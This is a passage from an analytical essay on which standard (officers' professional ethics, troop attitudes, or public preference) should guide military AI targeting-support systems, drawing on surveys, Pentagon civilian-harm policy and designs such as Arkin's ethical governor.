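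An army's standard can be stricter than the law. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, sharply restricted air strikes on houses in 2009. Many of the strikes he ruled out would have been lawful, but he believed that killing villagers was losing the war. Soldiers can also feel responsible for more than the law requires, which is little once an army has lawfully killed a civilian. In the experiments and surveys reported in *Service Members' Reactions to Amends for Lawful Civilian Casualties*, most service members thought the army should still respond to such a death, and they felt remorse even though it was lawful. Many supported an apology and a review of policy, and they tended to think the usual small cash payment was not enough.

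Professional ethics also limits obedience. When UMass Amherst (2025) polled 818 active-duty American troops, 80% understood that they must uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders. Senior officers claim more latitude. Just Security describes a survey of war-college officers with about 20 years' service, in which 87% believed they could sometimes disobey a lawful order from civilian leaders if it was immoral or unwise. An officer follows the law when he refuses to commit a crime, but his profession's ethics can't by itself give him the authority to overrule an elected government by refusing an order he thinks is unwise.

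### Where armies write their standards down

The broadest documents are codes of values. The US Army's values are loyalty, duty, respect, selfless service, honor, integrity and personal courage. *Educating for Restraint* explains that this approach appeals to armed forces because it assumes that soldiers can acquire virtues through training and practice. But the values can conflict. Loyalty might lead one officer to call in artillery to protect his platoon, while respect might lead another to send the platoon in to spare nearby villagers.

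Rules of engagement are more specific. They are orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force. Commanders can make them stricter than the law, but soldiers keep the right to defend themselves.

Civilian-harm policy covers the staff work before and after an attack. The Pentagon issued an unusually detailed plan in August 2022, after years of heavy civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), later evaluated them. Under the plan, specialists joined the regional commands to study civilian life around possible targets. Red teams would argue against planned strikes to catch mistaken identifications. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence handled training, data and research.

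The Pentagon also adopted five principles for AI in 2020 that require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These mainly concern how people build, test and supervise a system. A program that satisfied all five could recommend the strike on the depot or advise against it, so a developer would have to consult the rules of engagement and the civilian-harm policy to learn which it should do.

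### A lawful strike that a commander might refuse

One reason to follow officers is that they know from experience how often intelligence is wrong and what a bomb does to the building next door. Unlike voters, they can face a court martial for an attack and may have to live with having killed a family. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has spoken of "the heartbreaking impact of where things have gone wrong". Officers who settled their views on civilian deaths before a war may also hold to them when the public is furious.

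Suppose rockets from the depot have killed sixty people in the attacker's capital. A strike tonight would destroy the remaining rockets and kill a family of six next door. The army's lawyers agree that six deaths would not be excessive, and most of the public wants the strike. The commander refuses and instead sends soldiers to ambush the trucks that will collect the rockets. This puts the soldiers in danger, and a truck may get past them. The duty of precautions does not clearly require him to accept those risks, so either choice is lawful, but he is following the stricter moral principle of due care.

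Anyone who wants software to imitate this commander needs to know his reason. He may think the family's lives are worth the risk, or he may need the town's help next month. Many officers argue that restraint has military benefits. Matthew Isler, a retired general who led American air operations over Mosul in 2017, calls operational effectiveness and limiting civilian harm "two sides of the same coin", in remarks collected by Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group. This argument is plausible in a counterinsurgency, where killing villagers helps the enemy recruit, but less obvious in an air campaign against a country the attacker doesn't plan to occupy. If restraint rests only on its military benefits, we should expect a system that learned it from officers' decisions to drop it whenever those benefits disappear.

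Officers also give moral reasons for restraint. General Bryan Fenton, then head of Special Operations Command, told Congress that protecting civilians is "part of who we are and what we stand for". A record of decisions alone wouldn't show which reason mattered most, so a developer would also have to collect officers' explanations and test the system on cases where restraint brings no military gain.

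### What soldiers in Iraq believed

*U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007) reports that Army medical staff surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in August and September 2006. It was the fourth such survey of mental health and the first to ask about ethics. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, according to Wood (2007), in *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. About four in ten of each group would have allowed torture to save a comrade. Asked what was close to a direct question about due care, only about a quarter said they would risk their own safety to help a noncombatant in danger.

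Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) report in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* that 13% of the soldiers admitted to needlessly damaging private property and 6% to needlessly hitting or kicking a noncombatant. Eleven percent said members of their unit "modify" the rules of engagement to get a mission done. Only 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

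A developer who aligned a system by polling these troops would get a worse standard than the one their army taught. However, the sample does not represent the whole force. The U.S. Army's *The Embedded Morality in FM 3-24* notes that it came from units with "the highest level of combat exposure". Not everyone who failed to agree with the statement about dignity was hostile to civilians, since only 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

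The survey does weaken the idea that soldiers stay calm when the public is angry. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. Clark illustrates the problem with an invented squad leader whose sergeant, a close friend, is killed by a land mine. Two weeks later he has to lead his men into a village while suppressing his rage at the people of that country. If a squad like his holds its fire, it may be more because people outside the squad enforce the rules than because of the men's own opinions.

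General David Petraeus, who commanded the coalition forces in Iraq when the survey results came out, wrote to his troops that they must not let their emotions lead them to commit "hasty, illegal actions". His letter is an example of the professional military ethics that an army teaches and enforces. The survey showed that the troops had absorbed much less of that teaching than he wanted.

*In the Crossfire or the Crosshairs?* (Kahl, 2007) reached a more favourable conclusion about the conduct of American forces in Iraq. Kahl found that they respected noncombatant immunity better than many people believed, and that they improved over time. He credits the military's culture, which had absorbed the principle since Vietnam and which he describes as an "annihilation-restraint paradox", a commitment to overwhelming but lawful force. He thinks American operations still probably killed more civilians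 than was necessary. His conclusion is compatible with the survey, because a soldier who has little respect for civilians may still hold fire if his sergeant and the rules of engagement require it.

### What training changes

The Army general in charge of central Iraq ordered ethics training for all his soldiers after a second survey, in 2007, produced much the same results. Officers showed their immediate subordinates clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and led a discussion, and the subordinates then did the same for their own. Each session took 60 to 90 minutes. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 about three months after it. The share who admitted to damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

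Those effects are large for about an hour of discussion, and the training alone probably doesn't explain them. The study had no untrained brigade for comparison, so a quieter stretch of the war could explain some of the improvement. Soldiers had also just learned which answers their officers wanted, which may have influenced what they reported. The frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else, and post-traumatic stress did not predict it after the researchers controlled for combat.

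Longer training has uneven effects. In *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, Bell (2022) surveyed cadets at West Point, the Army's academy, and in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students at ordinary universities. He describes their choices as a trilemma between completing the mission, protecting their own troops and protecting civilians. An army can usually achieve only two of these. If an enemy outpost stands beside a family's house, the army can bomb the outpost and endanger the family, storm it and endanger its own soldiers, or leave it alone and give up the mission.

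According to Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragoon*, first-year cadets at West Point and in ROTC tended to reject killing a civilian to accomplish a mission but to accept it to save a soldier. Final-year cadets in both programmes were less willing to kill civilians for the mission. At West Point they had also turned against killing civilians to save soldiers, but in ROTC that view had not changed. Civilian students' answers were stable over the same four years, so age does not explain the shift. Military training can therefore teach officers to put civilians ahead of their own troops, but it may have to be as intensive as West Point's.

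Officers' political leanings also matter. In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed future officers in 12 ROTC battalions. Cadets who leaned Democratic generally gave more priority to protecting civilians than those who leaned Republican, and training only partly closed the gap. An army that asked its officers to label training examples would need to check whether the labels varied with party, or the system could reflect the politics of those who volunteered.

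The ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) studied the Australian and Philippine armies and several armed groups. It concluded that fighters show more restraint when they are taught the values behind the law along with the law itself. This supports using professional ethics to make people follow the law. But a program has no identity as a soldier to appeal to, so the finding gives no reason to think a system would follow the law better if its developers added a code of honour.

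British evidence suggests that officers find choices like the depot one difficult. The Jubilee Centre's *Soldiers of Character* (2023) tested junior British Army officers on moral dilemmas. The officers embraced the Army's values, but scored worse when they had to balance compassion for others against the objectives of the mission. They were also better at identifying the worst course of action than at giving reasons for a choice. Such officers could help a developer mark the strikes that a system must never suggest, but their rankings of the remaining options would be less dependable.

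### Whose soldiers, and whose army

Critics can fairly object that a profession will favour its own members. *Identifying Moral Perspective Preferences* (2025) notes that soldiers often say they fight for each other. A platoon would probably fight badly if its members cared no more about one another than about strangers. But this loyalty makes soldiers poorly suited to deciding how much danger to shift from themselves to civilians. The ROTC cadets and the survey from Iraq both suggest that the bias is real.

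The public has the same bias, though, as the choice between artillery and a house-to-house assault showed, and nobody trains the public to overcome it. West Point's results show that a profession can at least try to correct its members' loyalties. The better reply to the objection is that the system should be built on the rules an army adopts after deliberation, rather than on its officers' opinions. A stated limit on air strikes near houses protects civilians even when the officer at the screen would rather protect his friends.

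Professional ethics also differs from one army to another, as the gap between American and Israeli officers' judgements of proportionality showed. Neither army need be wrong, because both can go beyond what the law requires to different degrees. But the differences cause difficulty when allies share a targeting system. If one ally's rules forbid a strike that another's allow, the program needs to apply either the rules of whoever is making the decision or the strictest rules in the coalition. A company that shipped the same default setting to every army would in effect be applying one army's ethics to the rest.

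### How quickly Washington changed the standard

Professional ethics can restrain an angry public only if political leaders cannot quickly discard it. In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked his top commanders to choose among three ways to shrink the civilian-harm programme: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish it. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut, the mildest option, and two rejected all three, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Only the Department of the Army, led by a civilian appointee, wanted to end the programme.

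Hegseth cut the civilian protection staff by far more than 65%, from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command kept one specialist out of 16. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine. It also scrapped a database of civilian harm while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. That is a bad combination because people need records of past harm to check whether a program's estimates are accurate.

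The changes went beyond this programme. Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers, who advise commanders on the law of war (The Intercept, 2026). He also promised hundreds of generals and admirals "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam, for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026), that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of targets.

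Much of this happened without a formal change of policy. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it to run the centre, but the law was still in force when the Inspector General reported a year later. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals to cut the programme, but the Inspector General found that officials had already stopped the funding and the meetings. The Inspector General also warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. The programme had struggled with hiring and weak oversight even before the cuts. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of its 11 objectives and partly completed the other four.

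The Pentagon confirmed that American strikes in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians. On the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026, an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to early accounts of the investigation, outdated intelligence was to blame. This doesn't prove that the cuts were responsible, but the programme was meant partly to prevent mistaken identification.

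After the cuts, the same commanders endorsed an April 2026 proposal by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, to rebuild the programme with 70 full-time staff. At the end of August the Pentagon was still only exploring a partial restoration, according to WJCT's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting at NATO headquarters about protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the effort.

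Software would make such reversals easier. An officer who learned restraint as a lieutenant may still practise it as a general, and he can object when a new minister wants something else. One defence official told the investigative newsroom ProPublica, whose story Defense One carried, that the programme would be "dead" without the commanders. A targeting-support system would apply a looser setting everywhere as soon as somebody installed it, without any older officers to argue against the change. Professional ethics can steady such a system only if its settings are about as hard to change as officers' convictions. That requires at least a written record of each change and a chance for commanders to object before it takes effect.

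### Turning military values into tests for machines

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to measure whether software makes decisions consistent with military values. Its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, deals with battlefield triage, where medics must decide which casualties to treat first. Experienced medics disagree about hard cases, so there are no agreed right answers. The researchers instead identify attributes, such as attitudes to risk, that distinguish one trusted decision-maker from another, and build algorithms to match a chosen profile. DARPA planned to test the algorithms by showing triage professionals a set of decisions, without revealing whether a person or a program had made them, and asking which decision-maker they would delegate to.

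*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu et al., 2024), an early paper from this work, presents 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert, the idea that people who behaved badly should wait longer for treatment. The researchers could steer open language models towards a chosen attribute through instructions, without further training. So imitating a particular kind of decision-maker is feasible, at least in short written cases, but somebody still has to decide which kind.

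DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which followed in 2024, is closer to weapons. It aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. The researchers vary simulated scenarios to see where a system's behaviour becomes unacceptable, and take the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a starting point. Those principles do not specify how heavily to weigh harm to civilians, such as the family beside the depot, against military advantage, so whoever writes the scenarios has to choose a weight or leave it out of the score.

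In the Moment's measure of trust would also need to change before anyone used it for targeting. Medics who disagree about triage are all trying to save the casualties in front of them, but officers choosing a strike are weighing their own side's interests against the lives of civilians, who have no part in the test. An officer who puts his own troops first might delegate to a system that does the same, and the system would score high for trust even if its choices would kill many civilians.

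## Popular preference as the standard

The law leaves open how many villagers a commander may endanger to protect a platoon. The officers who might label a system's training examples and the engineers who would build it are unelected, so a citizen can reasonably ask why they should settle that question without consulting the public.

Public opinion could set the standard for a targeting-support system, with the majority prevailing whatever its reasons, or it could serve as evidence for whoever sets the standard. People's reasons would matter a great deal in the second case. The survey respondent who called Iranians cockroaches would have one vote like everyone else if the majority decided, but his answer would be worthless as evidence, because hatred of Iranians has no bearing on when killing them is justified.

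### What citizens can authorise

Democratic governments need their citizens' authorisation to fight wars. Citizens also fund wars through taxes, and some lose children in them. If the people who authorise something and bear its burdens are entitled to set its terms, then citizens are entitled to decide how their army kills, including how its software is configured.

Nobody can authorise an agent to do something he has no right to do himself. A homeowner may tell a guard how to protect the house, but he can't give the guard permission to shoot a burglar's children to frighten their father. In the same way, a hundred million voters have no more right to bomb the children of Mashhad than one voter does. A democrat can reply that this rules out only unlawful attacks, and that lawful choices remain, such as whether to destroy the rockets in the depot and kill the family next door, or to send soldiers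 to ambush the trucks. Voters have a real claim to be heard on that choice because the soldiers in danger are their own sons and daughters.

Citizens who pay for a war may have duties as well as rights. *The Changing Rules of War* (Sagan, 2017) argues that if soldiers should risk their lives to spare civilians, the society that sent them should also accept some risk of a longer war or defeat. Sagan's surveys on Iran suggest that many voters would refuse to accept that risk.

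Soldiers also kill in their fellow citizens' name. People share responsibility for what others do on their behalf, and anyone who shares responsibility for an act should have some say in it. This argument is compatible with McMahan and Fabre's view that most civilians contribute too little to a war to become liable to attack, because having a say requires much less responsibility than being liable to be killed. A small shareholder, for example, can object to a company's pollution without being guilty of it. The argument supports a power to forbid killings better than a power to command them, since sharing the blame for a killing gives someone good reason to want to stop it but no claim to insist that it happen.

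The case for following public preference is stronger on proportionality. Neither scholars nor officers could agree on k, the number of civilian deaths that one unit of military value can justify. If a system needs such a number, experts won't be able to supply it. Setting it requires a value judgment about what lives are worth, which the public or its representatives should make rather than an unelected group.

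Villagers living near a target could answer that they never chose the American public to decide for them either. This objection is serious, but it applies equally to generals and software companies. It is a reason to constrain whoever chooses k, but it doesn't give officers a stronger claim to choose. Laypeople also adjusted their answers to the value of the target less well than officers did, so they are probably better placed to choose a general level of caution than to judge individual strikes.

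These arguments are all stronger when the public wants more restraint than the law requires than when it wants less. A stricter limit does not wrong foreign civilians. But soldiers can die because of it, and most voters are not soldiers, so even a majority that wants more restraint owes its own troops a justification.

### When an intuition counts as evidence

Philosophers often appeal to intuitions. The revisionist case against Walzer relied partly on an intuition about the Normandy landings. If a philosopher's reaction to that case is evidence about morality, a layperson's reaction seems to be evidence too. Surveys can collect thousands of such reactions from people who have no theory to defend, while moral philosophers are few and have similar training. On this argument, survey results belong in moral inquiry even if they have no authority to settle moral questions.

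Asking more people makes a majority more reliable only under certain conditions, which the French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785. Suppose each person has the same probability p of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and judges independently of the others. A majority of 1,001 people will be right more than 99.9% of the time if p is 0.55, and wrong just as often if p is 0.45. A bias that everyone shares can push p below one half, and a larger group is then more likely to choose the wrong answer. People who take their opinion from the same president also aren't judging independently. Nobody can measure p for a moral question, so the case for trusting a majority has to depend on how its members reached their judgements.

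Many philosophers would test those judgements by reflective equilibrium, a method that the American philosopher John Rawls named. A person starts with his judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. Where a judgement and a principle conflict, he revises whichever he has less reason to trust, and he continues until his judgements and principles fit together. For example, if a principle implied that any number of soldiers must die to save one villager, most people would rightly revise the principle.

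Rawls set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The preference for bombing Mashhad does badly on these tests. It favours the respondents' own side, it shifts with the wording of the question, and many people expressed it minutes after agreeing that targeting civilians is always wrong. Someone who noticed that conflict would have to give up either the principle or the preference, and the preference is much less stable.

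People's reluctance to lose 50 soldiers to save 200 villagers is harder to dismiss. It also favours their own side, but philosophers who have studied the matter for years still disagree about how much danger soldiers must accept to protect civilians. The public's answer is some evidence that due care has a limit, but poor evidence of where that limit is.

### Where the public agrees with the revisionists

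Public opinion that departs from doctrine looks less like prejudice when a careful theory predicts it. Most Americans in the Eastland survey rejected the moral equality of soldiers, as revisionists do, although they had no stake in either imaginary country. They were also more lenient towards unwilling conscripts, as a theory based on responsibility would predict. That judgement passes Rawls's tests fairly well, and traditionalists shouldn't dismiss it as bias.

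Still, the agreement supports the theory less than it seems to, because revisionists built the theory partly on intuitions about self-defence that they share with the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war notes that both camps rely on assumptions about method so often that their disputes over particular questions can look like proxies for disputes about method.

The public and revisionists also disagree when civilians' lives are at stake. Many respondents excused the massacre of soldiers' families, which no leading revisionist would do, and people choosing in Esor did not take munitions work into account, as a revisionist would. The defensible part of the public's revisionism is about how to judge soldiers, and it gives a developer no reason to let a system accept more civilian deaths.

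### Which public

Anyone who bases a standard on popular preference has to decide whose preferences to include, because national publics differ. The ICRC's *People on War* (1999) surveyed people in Britain, France and the United States. The French and American interviews took place in the first week or so of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. About 44% of Americans said it was part of war to attack enemy fighters in populated villages, knowing that many civilians would die. Between a quarter and a third of Britons seemed willing to accept military action in largely civilian areas, and the French were the least willing. Beliefs about the law also varied, with 63% of Americans, 46% of Britons and 30% of the French saying that no law prevented attacks on populated areas.

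All three countries took part in that air campaign. If each air force had followed its own voters' preferences, a Yugoslav village would have been safer under French aircraft than under American ones. A coalition could average its members' opinions instead, but that average would still exclude the villagers' opinions.

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The people who live around a target are the most affected by a bombing, yet surveys on civilian deaths usually leave them out. The best evidence, from Janina Dill, suggests that they would not veto every attack, contrary to what a sceptic might expect. Such a veto would leave their attacker unable to fight even a just war.

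Dill, in *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality*, reports interviews in Kabul with 87 Afghan civilians who blamed coalition attacks for their injuries or the deaths of relatives. They lived in two camps for people who had fled the southern provinces of Helmand and Kandahar after air strikes, crossfire, shootings or artillery fire. Each described the attack, then answered questions about whether the harm was deliberate, whether the coalition could have avoided it, and who was to blame.

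Seventy of them thought the coalition had not meant to harm them, and 24 of those 70 put all the blame on the Taliban or another armed group. Of the 14 who thought the attack was deliberate, 12 blamed the coalition and none fully cleared it. Blame also varied with whether they thought the harm was avoidable. Among the 70, 51 believed that a more careful attack would have spared them. One accepted that the Americans were defending themselves but complained, "They could have used a bomb with less fire." Ten of the 17 who thought the harm unavoidable did not blame the coalition at all, compared with 14 of the 51.

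These views are close to the legal rules of distinction and precautions, but Dill found that interviewees' views did not match the rule of proportionality. The legal test depends on the military value of the particular attack, which most interviewees had not thought about or had no way of knowing. They cared about what the war was for. Of the 77 who answered the question, 69 said that killing civilians could be legitimate in pursuit of a legitimate war aim. But no interviewee thought the coalition's aims were fully legitimate. One said, "I would sacrifice my sons for peace, but their purpose is not peace."

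So they would have allowed some attacks, but only on a condition that they thought the coalition had not met. That condition would be awkward for a targeting system to apply, because each army thinks its own war aims are legitimate. The evidence is also limited, because displaced people in two camps don't represent Afghanistan and the question about a legitimate aim was hypothetical. The interviewees were also judging past attacks, which is different from consenting to future ones. Even so, these people who had lived in Afghan villages thought the attacker's intention mattered a good deal, unlike the Americans who were asked in a survey to choose between strikes on such a village.

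### Conscience in the law

The law of war gives public conscience a role through the Martens clause, which first appeared in the preamble to a Hague Convention of 1899. Human Rights Watch (2018) quotes the version in Additional Protocol I. Under this version, in cases that no treaty covers, civilians and combatants are still protected by legal principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience".

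Lawyers disagree about what the clause adds. In a blog post for the ICRC (2017), the philosopher Robert Sparrow explains that powerful states usually read it narrowly, as a reminder that customary law still applies. Human rights organisations tend to read it broadly, as a source of law that could by itself prohibit a weapon no treaty mentions. Some authorities take a middle view and use the clause only to interpret existing treaties.

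The broad reading makes it important to know what the public conscience requires, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have used polls to find out. The Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian think tank, presented its survey to United Nations delegates with the Martens clause expressly in mind. According to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), 61% of 20,505 adults in 28 countries opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and 21% supported them. Two-thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill. India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents, though its sample, like those from nine other countries, was more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

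The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned that poll, and Human Rights Watch presented it as a call for political leaders to act in *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). In an earlier poll in ten European countries, 73% of respondents wanted their country to work towards a ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019). Despite this support, a UN conference in November 2026 failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

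Commentators disagree about whether such polls measure conscience at all. Human Rights Watch describes the dictates of public conscience as moral guidelines that can be found in the opinions of the public and of governments. According to Good Authority, opponents of a ban answer that public opinion is too fickle, divided and easy to manipulate to serve as a guide. In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Millar and Moon (2015) agree that the clause gives the public a say but think many polls are badly designed for the purpose.

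The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm the opposition was by telling some respondents that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose, and he concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience. Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that he had measured when people will set aside their moral concerns for practical reasons, whereas a conscience is supposed to restrain people from acting on such reasons. Her own 2013 survey of Americans had mentioned no advantages and let respondents explain their answers. A majority opposed the weapons. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

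Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that many people have no settled view of these weapons, and that in real politics somebody will always describe the advantages. He added that people often struggle to put moral attitudes into words, so open-ended questions have faults too. He argued that anyone who claims to speak for humanity about a weapon should have to meet a high bar.

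Carpenter is right about the concept, since the drafters wrote "conscience" and a wish to keep one's own soldiers safe is not a moral judgement about a weapon. But a conviction that weakens as soon as somebody mentions a benefit probably doesn't dictate anything. Horowitz's respondents were divided even before he mentioned any advantages, with 48% against the weapons and 38% in favour. Both researchers surveyed Americans. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a cross-national experiment from 2026, notes that most experiments have done the same and often used terrorist targets, which may inflate approval.

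Sparrow separates conscience from opinion. He calls the sum of individual opinions "the conscience of the public", and reserves "the public conscience" for the conclusions of an open and inclusive debate. People in such a debate have to give reasons that could persuade others, which pushes them beyond their own interests. The idea is attractive and resembles reflective equilibrium carried out by many people together. Sparrow wants the debate to include as broad a community as possible. The practical weakness is that until such a debate takes place, either side can claim that it would win.

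Anyone who cites polls against killer robots as evidence of public conscience should also explain why a poll in favour of bombing Mashhad doesn't count. One answer is that the Martens clause, by its wording, applies only to cases that treaties don't cover, and its purpose is to preserve protection. The Protocol already forbids attacks on civilians, so no majority, however large or thoughtful, can use the clause to weaken that ban.

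### What people think of military AI

Polls about killer robots don't show what people think of software that suggests targets to an officer. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked about both in a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. Three, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes, did not directly involve killing. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

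On average, people in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and gave the lowest rating to the system that kills without human intervention. But that system's average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper also gives the midpoint as 3.5, which is wrong for a scale from 1 to 7.) Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

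The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society. Each extra point on that measure was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions made practically no difference to support across the six uses, though it predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear what adversaries will do with AI and want their own country to have it too.

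These results are a weak mandate for targeting-support systems. The questions about benefits covered economic growth, crisis planning, existential threats and whether AI would help parties communicate with voters. Optimism about these things is no reason to trust a program that picks targets for air strikes. None of the six descriptions mentioned civilians or how often the software makes mistakes. The survey also left out Ukraine, Israel and other places where people have seen such systems used or have lived under attack. It shows that most of these publics would tolerate AI advice about targets, but not what standard they want the advice to follow.

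### Building a machine from votes

Researchers have tried to turn public judgements into a standard for machines. The Moral Machine, a website that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, asked visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. In 2018, Edmond Awad and his colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors mostly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The visitors had chosen to take part, and many were young men, so the results don't represent the world's population.

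In 2017, a German government ethics commission ruled that a car must not choose between victims by age or other personal features. Its reasoning resembles the law of war's rule against valuing civilians by nationality. Public authorities should not act on some preferences, even if they are widespread.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used about 18 million of the website's comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a program that could decide new cases. For each voter, the program learned a weight for each feature of a case, such as the number of passengers or their ages. It then averaged these weights across voters. To decide a new case, it multiplied each option's features by the average weights, added up the results and picked the option with the highest total.

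The arithmetic shows what would go wrong in war. Suppose a system learned from Esor that one American soldier counts as much as 150 foreign civilians, and also learned a penalty c for aiming at civilians, measured in soldiers' lives. It would score the choice about Mashhad as follows:

ground war = −20,000

bombing = −(100,000 ÷ 150) − c ≈ −667 − c

With these illustrative figures, the system would choose the ground war only if c were greater than about 19,333. If 40,000 soldiers would die in the invasion, c would have to exceed 39,333. Enough expected deaths would outweigh any penalty, however large, whereas the legal ban applies no matter how many soldiers would die. Many citizens may believe in an absolute ban, but averaging treats their belief as a finite weight.

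More recent projects ask the public for rules rather than verdicts on cases. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, then trained a model on the proposals that had broad support. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries with its own rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of them.

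For war, asking the public for rules would work better than asking for verdicts, because support for the Geneva Conventions held fairly steady in Gift's experiments. A developer could also require a principle to win support from groups that usually disagree, so that a hawkish majority couldn't impose it alone. But these projects were about chatbots, and many of the people a badly behaved chatbot might harm are its users, who can complain or stop using it. A family living beside an ammunition depot has neither option. Armies also keep their target lists and intelligence secret, so the public could not easily check whether a system was following the rules it had approved.

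A public panel could still advise on questions that the law leaves open, such as how much extra danger soldiers should accept to spare a family. Before voting, its members would need to hear from officers, lawyers and soldiers who would bear the risk. The panel could include refugees and survivors of earlier air strikes to represent the villagers whom the next war will endanger, since nobody knows who those villagers are. It could give them enough seats that the attacking country's citizens could not simply outvote them.

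## What each standard does inside a targeting-support system

A general, a court or a panel of citizens can state a standard in words, such as "spare the family next door if you can", but someone has to turn it into training examples, forbidden categories, numbers and a screen layout before software can apply it. The same standard can produce different recommendations depending on how that person does it.

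### Where a standard enters

Many of these systems learn from examples that people have labelled. An analyst marks one satellite image as an ammunition store and another as an ordinary warehouse, or a lawyer marks a past strike as acceptable. These labels can contain judgements that look like facts. If analysts counted every adult man found dead at a bombed site as a fighter, the system would learn that such strikes kill few civilians, and it would underestimate the harm of the next one. Nobody reviewing the system's rules would notice the error, because it would be in the labels. The experts' disagreement about proportionality would also be hidden there, spread across thousands of separate labels.

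A fixed prohibition is easier to inspect. It removes an option before the system compares the rest. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed an early design of this kind for armed robots in 2009. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor stood between the part of the program that proposed an attack and the weapon. It checked each proposal against constraints drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and let an attack proceed only if no constraint forbade it and at least one required it. It then looked for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to the surroundings, and blocked the attack if the harm was still too great for the importance of the target.

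Anyone can read a list of constraints and argue about it, which is an advantage over a standard hidden in labels. But a constraint against firing on schools protects a school only if the robot has recognised it as one. The last step also needs a figure for how much harm each kind of target justifies, and scholars and officers could not agree on that figure.

The system also needs a minimum confidence level for classifying a building as military, and it may have a limit on the number of expected civilian deaths.

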